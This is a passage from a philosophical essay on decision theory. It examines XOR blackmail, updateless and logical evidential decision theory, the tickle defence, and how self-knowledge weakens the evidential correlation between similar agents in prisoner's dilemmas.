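Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem. That supposition is at least possible, since such agents exist. But the tickle defence would then apply again. If she conditions on being that kind of agent, the supposition becomes less informative as she learns what kind she is. If she intervenes on it, she changes only her own kind, not her twin's.

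### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument that self-knowledge can't rescue evidential theory is a story about a letter. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". It goes as follows:

1. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true.
2. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it is true. The predictor also works out whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter.
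3. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she would pay, or it has termites and she would refuse.
4. The letter explains all this and asks for $1,000.
5. She receives it.

| | House is sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

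Now that she has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that the house is sound, and refusing would be conclusive evidence that it has termites. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and people with sound houses receive the letter only if they would pay.

The tickle defence doesn't help because it applies to hidden causes that influence an agent through her motives, and termites have no influence on hers. Before the letter came, whether she would pay was independent of whether she had termites. The letter creates the correlation. Two fair dice are independent in the same way, but someone who learns that their sum is seven can work out either number from the other. That person may know everything about how the first die was thrown, but if they don't yet know how it landed, they will learn something new about the second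 from seeing the result. Similarly, a woman with perfect knowledge of her beliefs, desires and decision rule will still learn from her choice whether she has termites. Even if she is almost certain that she will pay, she would learn from refusing that she has them.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already used a similar case against Eells in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An automated trader assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the trader's behaviour sends it a letter of the same kind, asking for $100 million. A trader disposed to pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million.

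A functional decision theorist refuses, because in her graph the output of her function affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether there are termites.

Evidentialists can reply that paying is right for someone who already has the letter, because among people who receive it, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Functional theorists instead count the money each kind of agent loses overall, including when no letter arrives. But Schwarz points out that evidentialists needn't accept this measure of success, and by an evidential measure their own theory will often do better.

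Another answer is that an evidential theorist who thought about such letters in advance would commit herself to refusing, because before any letter arrives, a policy of refusing is better news than a policy of paying. This defends the theory as a guide to planning, but she still pays if she receives a letter without having considered the possibility beforehand.

The result of Jeffrey's ratifiability test is less obvious and depends on what exactly the predictor foresees. Suppose the predictor foresees only her decision and not any slip in carrying it out. If she has decided to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, so failing to pay would save her $1,000. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, while refusing is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification can't keep her from paying, which is true with their infallible predictor, who foresees the act itself, but not with one who foresees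 only the decision.

They allow one other exception, for an evidential agent who is certain that she won't pay. She can't condition on paying, so she refuses. But someone would first have to work out that refusing is best and then convince her that she will refuse, so the theory would contribute nothing.

XOR blackmail is a counterexample to the claim that enough self-knowledge always makes evidential and causal decision theory agree. It doesn't settle whether self-knowledge removes the correlation between twins, because that correlation has a different origin. But it does raise a problem for an evidentialist who cooperates with her twin. If her only reason is that the correlation remains despite her self-knowledge, she has the same reason to pay the blackmailer. A functional theorist can cooperate with her twin and refuse to pay the blackmailer, provided that her graph is right.

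### Functions that are similar but not the same

The functional rule does not settle what happens when the other agent's function is only similar to the agent's own. An intervention on F changes whatever depends on F, and the agent has to know in advance what depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is the lack of a method for learning this from observation and experiment.

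Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will match one's choice 90 percent of the time. The rule supports this if the opponent runs F and makes mistakes one time in ten, because intervening on F then raises the opponent's chance of cooperating from 0.1 to 0.9. But if the opponent runs a different function that agrees with F on nine problems out of ten, it is unclear whether intervening on F should change the opponent's choice at all.

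Yudkowsky deals with imperfect predictors by drawing an arrow, with a probability attached, from the agent's computation to the prediction. The arrow runs this way because a change in how the agent reasons would change the prediction, while a change in the prediction would not change how she reasons. Yudkowsky calls this argument "somewhat ad-hoc", and it doesn't apply to two people who merely think alike, because neither is modelling the other and a change in how one reasons would not change how the other reasons.

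There are at least three ways to fill the gap. They give different answers about screening off.

On the strictest view, the two agents either run the same function or they don't, so d is 1 or 0 (apart from trembles). *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that they need to share only a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind, so they could agree about the dilemma and nothing else. They also don't need to take the same steps, because Yudkowsky treats two procedures as one if they provably give the same answer. The young Gauss supposedly added the numbers from 1 to 100 by a short cut and got 5050, the answer his classmates would have reached by adding them one at a time.

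Even so, at some point a small change to one agent must break the link altogether. William MacAskill makes this objection about Newcomb's problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose some physical process gives people a tendency to take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the opaque box. A functional theorist would treat this like the lesion and take both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, predicts from it what each person will do, and puts the money in on that basis. The functional theorist would presumably take one box. But between these cases are many others, with predictors who understand less and less of what they are doing, and it is implausible that the right choice should flip at some tiny difference between them.

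MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two agents run the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It is computing something else if the sign means what it does here, but doing the same sums in a different notation if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is correct. This matters less for twins who share a language and a purpose than for agents built differently, where someone has to decide which of one agent's outputs counts as the other's "cooperate".

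Yudkowsky also suggests a variable that selects which of several computations the other party runs. This gives the shared-procedure model, in which d equals r, the probability that the other agent runs the same procedure. A tiny difference between the agents no longer reverses the advice, as long as the agent is unsure whether the other runs the same procedure. Knowing her own motives doesn't reduce r, so screening off does not return.

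But once she knows that the other agent's function is different, r is zero, however similar the functions are. She could replace r with the probability that the two functions give the same answer in this problem, but independent agents often give the same answer too. To allow for that, she would have to ask how much she can infer about one answer from the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional theorists hope to condition on F instead of intervening on it. If H is the output of the other agent's function, d is then the probability that H is "cooperate" given that F is "cooperate", minus the probability that H is "cooperate" given that F is "defect". Any degree of similarity between the agents can count. Nobody yet has a formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false statement about what a function returns, but an agent who is unsure of F can estimate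 them roughly.

This option makes screening off possible again. Suppose two agents both begin by asking whether a certain argument for cooperating is sound. Each then weighs the answer against considerations of her own and follows it nine times in ten. Their functions differ, but they share a step. The mathematics is the same as in the hidden-trait model, with the soundness of the argument in place of the trait, so d falls from 0.64 when the agent has no idea whether the argument is sound to zero when she is certain. She may still not know what she will do, but the rest of her decision depends only on her own considerations. Knowing the result of the shared step therefore screens off the evidence her choice would give about the other agent, just as knowing about the tickle does in the tickle defence.

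With a threshold of 1/3, she should therefore cooperate if she must choose before examining the argument, and defect if she has examined it thoroughly. The next table compares these verdicts with those of the other rules. Its last row is for a theorist who intervenes on the shared step instead of on F.

| Rule | Gap before she settles the shared question | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
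| Probability of sameness | r (0 if she knows the functions differ) | r (0 if she knows the functions differ) |
| Conditioning on F | 0.64 | 0 |
| Intervening on F, with the shared question upstream | 0 | 0 |
| Intervening on the answer to the shared question | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Intervening on F gives no reason to cooperate here, because it cuts the arrow from the shared question to F, just as a causal theorist's intervention cuts the arrow from F to the choice. Intervening on the shared question keeps the link even when the agent knows her own reasoning. But then she has to imagine a bad argument being sound, or a sound one being bad, which is hard to see as one of her options. A functional theorist could reply that the output of F is also a mathematical fact, and the agent still treats it as an option. The theory lacks a rule for deciding how far upstream an agent may intervene.

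### Logical evidential decision theory

An evidential theorist can also treat the conclusion of her reasoning as what she is choosing, and condition on F instead of on her act. This is sometimes called logical evidential decision theory. In the twin dilemma with trembles, it gives a gap of 0.98 in every row of the table except the last, where she is certain of F and can't condition on its returning "defect". So self-knowledge affects it almost as little as it affects the functional rule.

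The theory behind the functional reply may not be new. An agent who learns about the world from experience has no obvious reason to keep her uncertainty about logic separate from her uncertainty about facts. When she conditions on an act, she will revise her opinions about both. An evidential theorist would have to make a special effort to avoid this.

It is harder to say whether this theory differs from one that intervenes on F. A clear test would need a logical fact that influences both the agent's decision and something that should be irrelevant to that decision. One candidate is an unknown fact about which laws of physics are likely. Suppose it affects how many planets there are and, through evolution, how many creatures like chewing gum. Someone who conditions on her decision to chew gum might then learn something about the number of planets, while someone who intervenes on that decision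 would not.

The tickle defence seems to remove the difference. The laws of physics could affect her decision only through her tastes, impulses and habits of thought, so if she already knows these, she learns nothing more about planets from her decision. Impulses might sometimes override her reasoning and keep her act correlated with the laws, but her conclusion would not be correlated with them, and she is choosing her conclusion. This defence requires the same self-knowledge as Eells's did, and the two rules could still lead an agent who knows herself less well to different choices.

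The logical evidential and functional theories disagree about XOR blackmail, even for an agent with perfect self-knowledge, because they treat the observed arrival of the letter differently. The logical evidential theorist takes it as given and pays, whereas the functional theorist considers that a different output might have meant no letter.

Suppose two agents share only one step of their reasoning. Before one of them has examined the shared argument, conditioning on F gives a gap of 0.64 and intervening on F gives none. After she has settled the argument, both methods give a gap of zero and both theorists defect. Exact twins have no private considerations left once the shared steps are done, so both theorists cooperate as long as the conclusion is in any doubt.

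## Judging the correlation from before the self-knowledge was gained

An agent can accept that self-knowledge has reduced d to zero and still not base her choice on the new value. On this view, she should use the correlation as it stood before she examined herself, because similar agents do better if they all do this than if they all act on what they find. The idea is easiest to see when the information is about other people.

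### A forecast that makes everyone defect

Oesterheld adds a character called the Devious Postal Worker to Hofstadter's 20-player game, in which cooperating gives each of the others $2 and defecting pays $5. The postal worker has handled the replies for years and can now predict them almost perfectly. When a player brings in a postcard marked "C" for cooperate, the postal worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back the card and a pen so she can change her answer.

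| | No forecast, and the others choose as she does | Forecast that one other cooperates | Forecast that all 19 others cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $38 | $2 | $38 |
| She defects | $5 | $7 | $43 |

Without a forecast, a player who expects the others to choose as she does compares $38 with $5 and cooperates. With one, she learns far more about the others from the forecast than from her own choice, so d falls almost to zero, and she compares $2 with $7 and defects. She would defect even if the forecast were that everyone else will cooperate. If only she heard the forecast, she would gain $5. But the postal worker talks to all the players, so nearly all of them defect and get $7 instead of $38. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

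Oesterheld's remedy is to decide, before going to the post office, to cooperate whatever the postal worker says. If similar players all do this, a forecast of defection can no longer be self-fulfilling.

A milder policy is to cooperate only after a forecast of universal cooperation. But if everyone follows it, a forecast of universal defection will come true just as reliably. Suppose the postal worker is equally likely to give either forecast when both would come true, and the other players either all share a given player's policy or all defect whatever they hear. A player who always cooperates gets $38 if the others share her policy and nothing if they don't. A player who cooperates only after a forecast of cooperation gets $21.50 on average if the others share her policy and $5 if they don't. Before she hears a forecast, a player does better by always cooperating if the chance that the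 others share her policy is above about 23 percent. But if she then hears that everyone else will defect, this policy has her give up $5 even though she knows the others don't share it.

### When the information is about oneself

In another version of the case, a psychologist replaces the postal worker, and two agents replace the 20 players. The agents share a hidden trait, and each acts on it nine times in ten. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3. While neither agent knows which form of the trait they have, d is 0.64 and cooperating is ahead by 0.92. The psychologist then correctly tells each of them which form it is. If the trait is all that links their choices, d drops to zero and defecting is ahead by 1. Both agents then defect and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

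Self-knowledge does the same kind of harm as the forecast did, but it is harder to guard against. A player can decide what to do before she reaches the post office, but self-knowledge often comes from the same thinking she needs to understand her decision. There may be no moment when she understands the game but doesn't yet know herself.

Eells's argument also applies to any commitment she makes in advance. A commitment to cooperate whatever she learns about herself is itself a decision based on her beliefs and desires. If she knows those beliefs and desires when she commits, and Eells's other premises hold, her commitment gives her no evidence about whether the other agent has made one too. An advance commitment therefore protects cooperation only if she makes it while she is still fairly ignorant of her own motives.

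### Updateless choice

Updateless decision theorists reply that the earlier standpoint need not be a moment when the agent actually made a decision. She should work out which policy looks best from a state of knowledge before the information arrived, and follow it now even if she never adopted it then. The evidential version of this rule differs from the ordinary one as follows:

- **Ordinary:** choose the act a with the highest E(V | act = a, information received)
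- **Updateless:** choose the policy π with the highest E(V | policy = π), then do what π prescribes for the information received

A policy specifies an act for each thing the agent might learn, so she doesn't have to ignore what she learns. In one of Oesterheld's examples, someone bites into an apple and finds that it tastes foul. Throwing it away is both the best act now and the act the best policy would have specified.

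The two rules disagree in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails. An ordinary evidential theorist keeps her money, because she already knows she won't get the $10,000. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so the updateless theorist pays.

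In the psychologist's case, the updateless agent compares a policy of cooperating regardless of the report with a policy of defecting regardless of it. If her policy is as good a sign of the other agent's policy as her act was of his act, she uses a d of 0.64 and cooperates. Unlike a functional decision theorist, she doesn't need to suppose that she is setting the output of a shared computation. She also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because refusing is the better policy when judged before any letter comes. An evidentialist who doesn't update can therefore cooperate with her twin and still refuse the blackmailer.

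The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that the effective correlation between two players is likely to be larger, perhaps much larger, for an updateless evidential agent than for an ordinary one, for whom it may be extremely small. The ordinary agent has seen other people face similar choices, so her own choice gives her little further evidence. Jeffrey's urn of tickets illustrates the difference. There d starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/(n + 3) after the ordinary agent has watched n other players draw, whatever they drew, so 97 observations reduce it to 0.01. An updateless agent considering a policy of cooperating whatever she sees would still use 1/3.

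Christiano has another argument for not updating, which doesn't depend on what an agent would have promised in advance. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of one half, and then a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time reports that the statement is true. She has many copies with calculators like hers, and she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 in 100 copies see the same report, and they will presumably bet as she does. If it is false, only 1 in 100 do. If she first updates to odds of 99 to 1 and then also allows for the number of copies who bet with her, she counts the same evidence twice and will accept odds of 99 × 99 to 1, as if she were 99.99 percent sure. Choosing a policy for all the copies without updating first gives the correct odds of 99 to 1.

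### Information that preserves the correlation and information that destroys it

Some information about a correlation does not weaken it. Finnveden (2023), in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, works out which kinds an evidential agent can safely use. Finnveden writes d_A(B | A) for the strength of the correlation between Alice's choice and Bob's under Alice's probabilities, and d_A(B | A, e) for its strength once those probabilities account for evidence e.

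The analysis excludes cases where one agent predicts the other. Finnveden assumes that Alice's act gives her no evidence about anything Bob will observe, apart from his own choice and its effects. Suppose Bob can find out whether e is true. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the correlation afterwards will be:

P(e) × d_A(B | A, e) + P(not e) × d_A(B | A, not e)

The assumption guarantees that e is as likely given that Alice cooperates as it is given that she defects, so this average equals the original d. The evidence may raise or lower d, but nobody can say in advance that it will lower it. In the shared-procedure model, for example, finding out whether the other agent runs the same procedure moves d from 0.6 to 1 or 0, but the average stays at 0.6.

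But once Bob takes his own choice as given, the probability that he cooperates is fixed at 1 or 0 whatever Alice does, so the difference d_A(B | A) is certain to be zero. Finnveden concludes that an agent can update on anything except its own choice and the effects of that choice.

The trait that the psychologist reveals is not an effect of either agent's choice, but learning it removes the correlation. The cooperative form of the trait has a probability of 0.9 if Alice cooperates and 0.1 if she defects, so Finnveden's assumption fails. The other agent cooperates with probability 0.9 given that form and 0.1 given the other. The product of the two differences, 0.8 × 0.8, equals the original 0.64, so no correlation remains once the trait is known. Finnveden's permission to update therefore doesn't extend to the self-knowledge that the tickle defence relies on.

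Evidence about how similar the agents are can be worth paying for. In Finnveden's symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay $1 to send the other $3. Suppose a test will show whether d, the amount by which one player's cooperation raises the probability of the other's, is 0.5 or 0.1. If both results are equally likely, cooperating without the test has an expected value of −$0.10. Taking the test and cooperating only if d is 0.5 has an expected value of $0.25, minus the price of the test.

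### What an evidential agent would want its successor to do

Finnveden argues that an ordinary evidential agent who could change her own decision rule would choose something other than updatelessness. *Naturalized induction*, an essay on a separate problem in decision theory, says the opposite in passing: that evidential decision theory recommends immediate self-modification to updatelessness.

Alice and Bob are each about to build a successor, and the two successors will play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each builder can choose either a machine that always defects or an updateless evidential agent. Two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will build an updateless agent. She also thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about what he will build or what it will do.

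An updateless successor would cooperate, since it would expect $4 (−$1 + 0.5 × $10) from cooperating and about nothing from defecting. But Alice isn't correlated with Bob or his successor, so she expects $4 if she builds the updateless agent and $5 if she builds the defecting machine. She therefore builds the machine. If her choice had been good enough evidence about Bob's, she would have wanted a successor that cooperated. In both cases, the successor she wants acts on the correlation she had when she built it and ignores any correlation of its own.

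Such a successor can keep learning who was correlated with Alice at that time and change whom it helps. But it must not treat her choice as known when judging these correlations. If it did, it would find that nobody else's choice could have been evidence about hers, and it would help no one.

Finnveden's three-agent example gives a surprising answer to what the successor should investigate. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a d of 0.5 and with no other correlations. Each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gains nothing by sending money to Bob, because that is a sign that Bob will send money to Carol. She should send it to Carol instead, because that is a sign that Bob will send money to Alice. Alice can pay $0.10 to find out whether one of these correlations is really 1 or 0.

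| Alice's policy, if the others do the same in their own positions | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice therefore has reason to find out who can treat her as correlated with them, but no reason to find out whom she is correlated with. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild". In games where the two players are in the same position, the two questions are the same.

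An evidential agent can use self-modification to preserve the correlation she still has with the other agent, but not to recover correlation she has already lost to self-knowledge. Suppose her choice of a policy is as good evidence about the other agent as her choice of an act, and the threshold c/b is 1/3. In the trait model, if she is 80 percent sure of her trait, d is about 0.53, and she can bind herself to cooperate whatever else she learns. If she is already 99 percent sure, d is 0.07, and she would bind herself to defect.

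A causal decision theorist has even fewer opportunities to protect herself by committing in advance. In another of Oesterheld's cases, Omega will copy her overnight and enter the copies in the 20-player game, with payoffs a thousand times larger. She should commit tonight to cooperating, because this will cause every copy to cooperate, and they will get $38,000 each instead of $5,000. Tomorrow will be too late, because a commitment by one copy will no longer affect what the others do. Two sisters never have this opportunity, because neither is a copy of the other.

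### Paying to avoid self-knowledge

An ordinary evidential agent who can't bind herself may have a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose she knows that she will cooperate if she doesn't examine her motives and defect if she does, and that there is an 80 percent chance that the other agent will make the same decision about self-examination. If an agent who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3, she can expect 1.4 if she avoids examining herself and 0.6 if she doesn't. She would therefore give up as much as 0.8 to avoid it. Finnveden lists this as one reason an evidential agent may have to avoid information, since learning more can end her correlation with agents who would otherwise have helped her.

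Eells could reply that the choice of whether to look is also a prisoner's dilemma, and that the same screening off applies to it. If the agent already knows what inclines her to look away, looking away gives her no good news about the other agent. But this reply works only if she already has the self-knowledge she is thinking of avoiding.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider a similar problem called Optional Newcomb. An agent will soon face Newcomb's problem, and the experimenters will tell her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. If they told her, she would take both boxes, and the predictor, having foreseen this, would have left the opaque box empty. An evidential theorist therefore pays the $1 not to be told. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this counts heavily against her, since she is paying to stop her later self from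 making a choice that she now thinks is bad. The agent who avoids examining her motives can defend herself in the same way.

This defence isn't available in their main case. Captors secretly toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He then forgets the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

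If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he must allow that this may be the second round and that he also paid in the first, in which case the light would have been red anyway. His probability of torture is then about 0.867. An evidential theorist who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay a dollar for this lower probability, even though paying can't change how the coin landed and no later decision depends on it. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that Lewis was right that evidential decision theory recommends acting to get good news about things the act can't affect, although they think Newcomb's problem fails to prove it.

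According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed calls a theory ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend this. They agree, but say that paying is foolish whatever one calls it. A ratifiability test would probably stop John from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein reject such tests because the tests sometimes rule out every option.

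Another reply relies on the view, held by some philosophers, that seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once. On this view, his probability of torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so he has no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. The figure of 0.867 comes from that version.

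They also say the tickle defence obviously doesn't help John, because what matters is what he actually chooses, not any inclination he can feel. This is clearest when he is certain that he always decides the same way, which makes his self in the other round a perfect twin. (They mention a version with a real twin instead of memory loss.) They say the case doesn't need such certainty, but without it, Eells could argue that John can already infer from knowing his motives what he probably did in the other round, so paying gives him no further evidence.

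An updateless evidential theorist keeps her dollar without needing any of these replies. Before she sees a light, her chance of torture is one half whether or not her policy is to pay, so paying would only lose her the dollar. She also has no reason to avoid examining her motives before a prisoner's dilemma, since what she finds won't change what she does. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky makes the general point that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant of anything, because she responds to information as her past self would have wanted. The essay's author agrees, but replies that the agent must still decide how far her acts should depend on what she learns, using beliefs that may be badly mistaken.

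### Which earlier state of knowledge counts

The main objection to updateless choice is that an agent has had many earlier states of knowledge, and what she should do can depend on which one she judges by. In the trait model, suppose an agent was 80 percent sure of her trait last year and 95 percent sure last month. Her d was 0.53 last year and 0.25 last month. With a threshold of 1/3, she should cooperate if she judges by last year's beliefs and defect if she judges by last month's.

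Going back as far as possible doesn't solve the problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that an agent able to learn about the world must start with a very broad range of hypotheses, some of them absurd. Suppose she initially gave a probability of one half to being in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If she is updateless, that possible reward would require her to update in the ordinary way on Earth too, even though she now knows the lizards don't exist.

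Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. By the usual updateless reasoning, an agent who pays once should pay forever, since before the toss she was just as likely to gain $10,000 a week as to lose $100 a week. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish still paying in the hundredth week, and considers a principle by which agents eventually accept each fact they learn. Demski does not go so far as to call this a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can refuse to learn. An agent who followed the principle in the twin dilemma might cooperate soon after gaining her self-knowledge, but would eventually defect.

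In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a more limited kind of revision. Their agents revise their original probabilities when they become aware of a possibility they had never thought of, then reconsider their plans using the revised probabilities. This helps someone who had never imagined that her upbringing might influence her choices, but not someone who had thought of this and didn't know how strong the influence was, because she has learned a fact rather than become aware of a new possibility.

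A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes instead that agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would then ignore a psychologist's report about themselves but accept the same conclusion if they had reached it by reasoning. The essay's author replies that there is no sharp boundary between calculation and observation. Noticing a motive through introspection, for example, is partly observation and partly working out what one would do.

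Even if everyone agreed on the right earlier standpoint, it would still be unclear why an agent should follow it now. Oesterheld answers that anyone who had reasoned correctly about these problems from the start would already have committed to being updateless. Finnveden's example of the two successors casts doubt on this, because Alice prefers a successor that is not updateless. In a comment on Demski's essay, Finnveden adds that he thinks even agents who are already updateless would choose successors with a different rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would preserve their own way of choosing.

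In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni entirely rejects the demand that earlier and later selves agree. DiGiovanni draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that the standards of rationality apply to a person at a single time. On this view, a person at different times is not one decision-maker, and what an earlier self would have wanted has no special authority. An updateless theorist can reply that agents who think this way will defect against each other whenever they know themselves well, and end up worse off. That is a good reason to make a commitment before examining one's motives. It has less force for someone who never made one and now finds that d is zero, because by her present estimate, she will lose c by cooperating and learn nothing about what the other agent will do.

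## What an unexpected choice would show about the other agent

To find d, an agent has to compare two choices, but if she knows herself well, she expects to make only one of them. If she is almost sure that she will cooperate, she can estimate fairly easily how likely the other agent is to cooperate given that she does. It is harder to estimate how likely the other agent is to cooperate given that she defects, because she has to ask what could have made her defect against her own expectation, and whether it would have made the other agent defect too.

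### A different conclusion or a slip

Suppose she and her twin run the same computation, which returns either "cooperate" or "defect". Her credence that it returns "cooperate" is x. Each twin has an independent chance e of a tremble.

This is the hidden-trait model again, with the output of the computation in place of the trait. Each twin acts on the output with probability 1 − e, so the formula becomes:

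d = x(1 − x)(1 − 2e)² / [x(1 − x)(1 − 2e)² + e(1 − e)]

If the agent finds herself defecting, there are two likely explanations. The computation may have returned "defect", in which case her twin has almost certainly defected as well. Or it may have returned "cooperate" and her hand slipped, in which case her twin has almost certainly cooperated. When she is nearly sure of the output and trembles are rare, d is close to the probability of the first explanation:

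d ≈ (1 − x) / [(1 − x) + e]

The next table compares an agent whose doubts are mostly about her reasoning with one whose doubts are mostly about her hands.

| | Doubts her reasoning | Doubts her hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the computation returns "defect" (1 − x) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a tremble (e) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance that she defects | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Chance that the computation returned "defect", given that she defects | 0.91 | 0.09 |
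| Twin cooperates, given that she cooperates | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Twin cooperates, given that she defects | 0.091 | 0.902 |
| d | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Both agents are 98.9 percent sure that they will cooperate, but one doubts her reasoning and the other doubts that she will carry out her decision correctly. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the first can expect 2.00 from cooperating and 0.27 from defecting, while the second can expect 1.97 and 2.70. Under evidential decision theory, the first should cooperate and the second should defect. So an agent can predict her choice almost perfectly and still learn a great deal about her twin from making it. Her self-knowledge weakens the evidence only if it makes a change in her reasoning less likely than a slip in carrying out her decision.

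Whether she should defect depends on the payoffs and on how much less likely the computation is to surprise her than her hands are. With a threshold of 1/3, she should defect if the computation is less than about half as likely to surprise her. With the dollar payoffs, it has to be about a thousand times less likely.

People who have time to think are probably more like the first agent. Someone who has to tick one of two boxes seldom ticks the wrong one, and can check the form before handing it in. If the second agent caught 99 of every 100 slips this way, e would fall to 0.0001 and d would rise from 0.09 to 0.91. Going over her reasoning again would instead lower d, because she would be surer of the output but no less likely to slip.

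The figures also hold only if slips are private, unlike the slips of van Fraassen's two prisoners. If the second agent shared half of her slips with her twin, d would be a little over one half, even though she would know her own reasoning just as well.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had hit it. Taking the better act would therefore be a sign that the agent had been compromised and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Because of this, evidential reasoning may rank the better act below the worse one. Soares and Fallenstein regard the correlation as spurious because it concerns what might lead to the act, not whether the act is a good idea.

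A twin could be in this position. If her reasoning almost certainly leads to defection, and she would cooperate only after some private malfunction, cooperating would give her no evidence about her twin, so she should defect, as she expected to. Near-certainty that she will defect can therefore support itself, unlike equal certainty that she will cooperate. The agent who doubts her hands is 99.9 percent sure that the computation returns "cooperate", yet on her figures defecting has the higher expected payoff. If the computation applies the evidential rule to those figures, it returns "defect", and she was wrong to be so sure. With her rate of trembles and a threshold of 1/3, she can't consistently be more than about 99.5 percent sure of cooperation.

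### When the other choice has no probability at all

Suppose now that the agent is certain of the output and never trembles. The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If she is certain not to perform A, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the ratio is undefined. So if she is certain not to defect, she can't calculate the expected payoff of defecting, and she can't use the evidential rule to compare it with cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this would happen routinely in a deterministic world, because a sufficiently accurate description of such a world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will take.

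She can't fill the gap by looking at cases where the probability is very small, because the answer depends on which cases she looks at. If trembles are impossible, d is 1 for every value of x below 1, however close to 1. If she is certain of the output, d is 0 for every possible rate of trembles, however low. If both doubts shrink in a fixed proportion, d can settle at any value between 0 and 1.

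Another option is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, treats conditional probabilities as basic, so an agent can have one even where the ratio is undefined. She can then say how likely her twin is to cooperate given that she defects, even though she is certain that she won't defect. But her other opinions no longer determine this probability. One agent could set it near 0 because she thinks defecting would mean that her reasoning had reached a different conclusion. Another could set it near 1 because she thinks defecting would mean that she had slipped in acting on her conclusion. Both would be certain that they will cooperate, but they would disagree about whether they should.

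Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) uses small probabilities in a way that favours cooperation. In a dependency equilibrium, each player maximises her expected payoff conditional on her own act, given a single probability distribution over what both players do. In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Spohn shows that joint cooperation with probability one is a dependency equilibrium. Because defection then has probability zero, he treats this case as the limit of a series of distributions in which defection is possible but increasingly rare.

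In the series Spohn uses, the two players' rare defections nearly always happen together. Someone who defects should therefore expect the other player to defect too, for a payoff of about 1 instead of about 2. If the rare defections were independent, she would expect the other player to cooperate, and her payoff from defecting would be about 3. Joint cooperation would then fail the test. Spohn's definition requires only that an outcome pass for some series, so it shows that players can rationally cooperate if they think of deviations as shared, not that they should think of them that way. Joint defection also passes, and Spohn says players are free to break the "entanglement" between their choices, in which case they defect.

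### Whether a deliberating agent can predict herself

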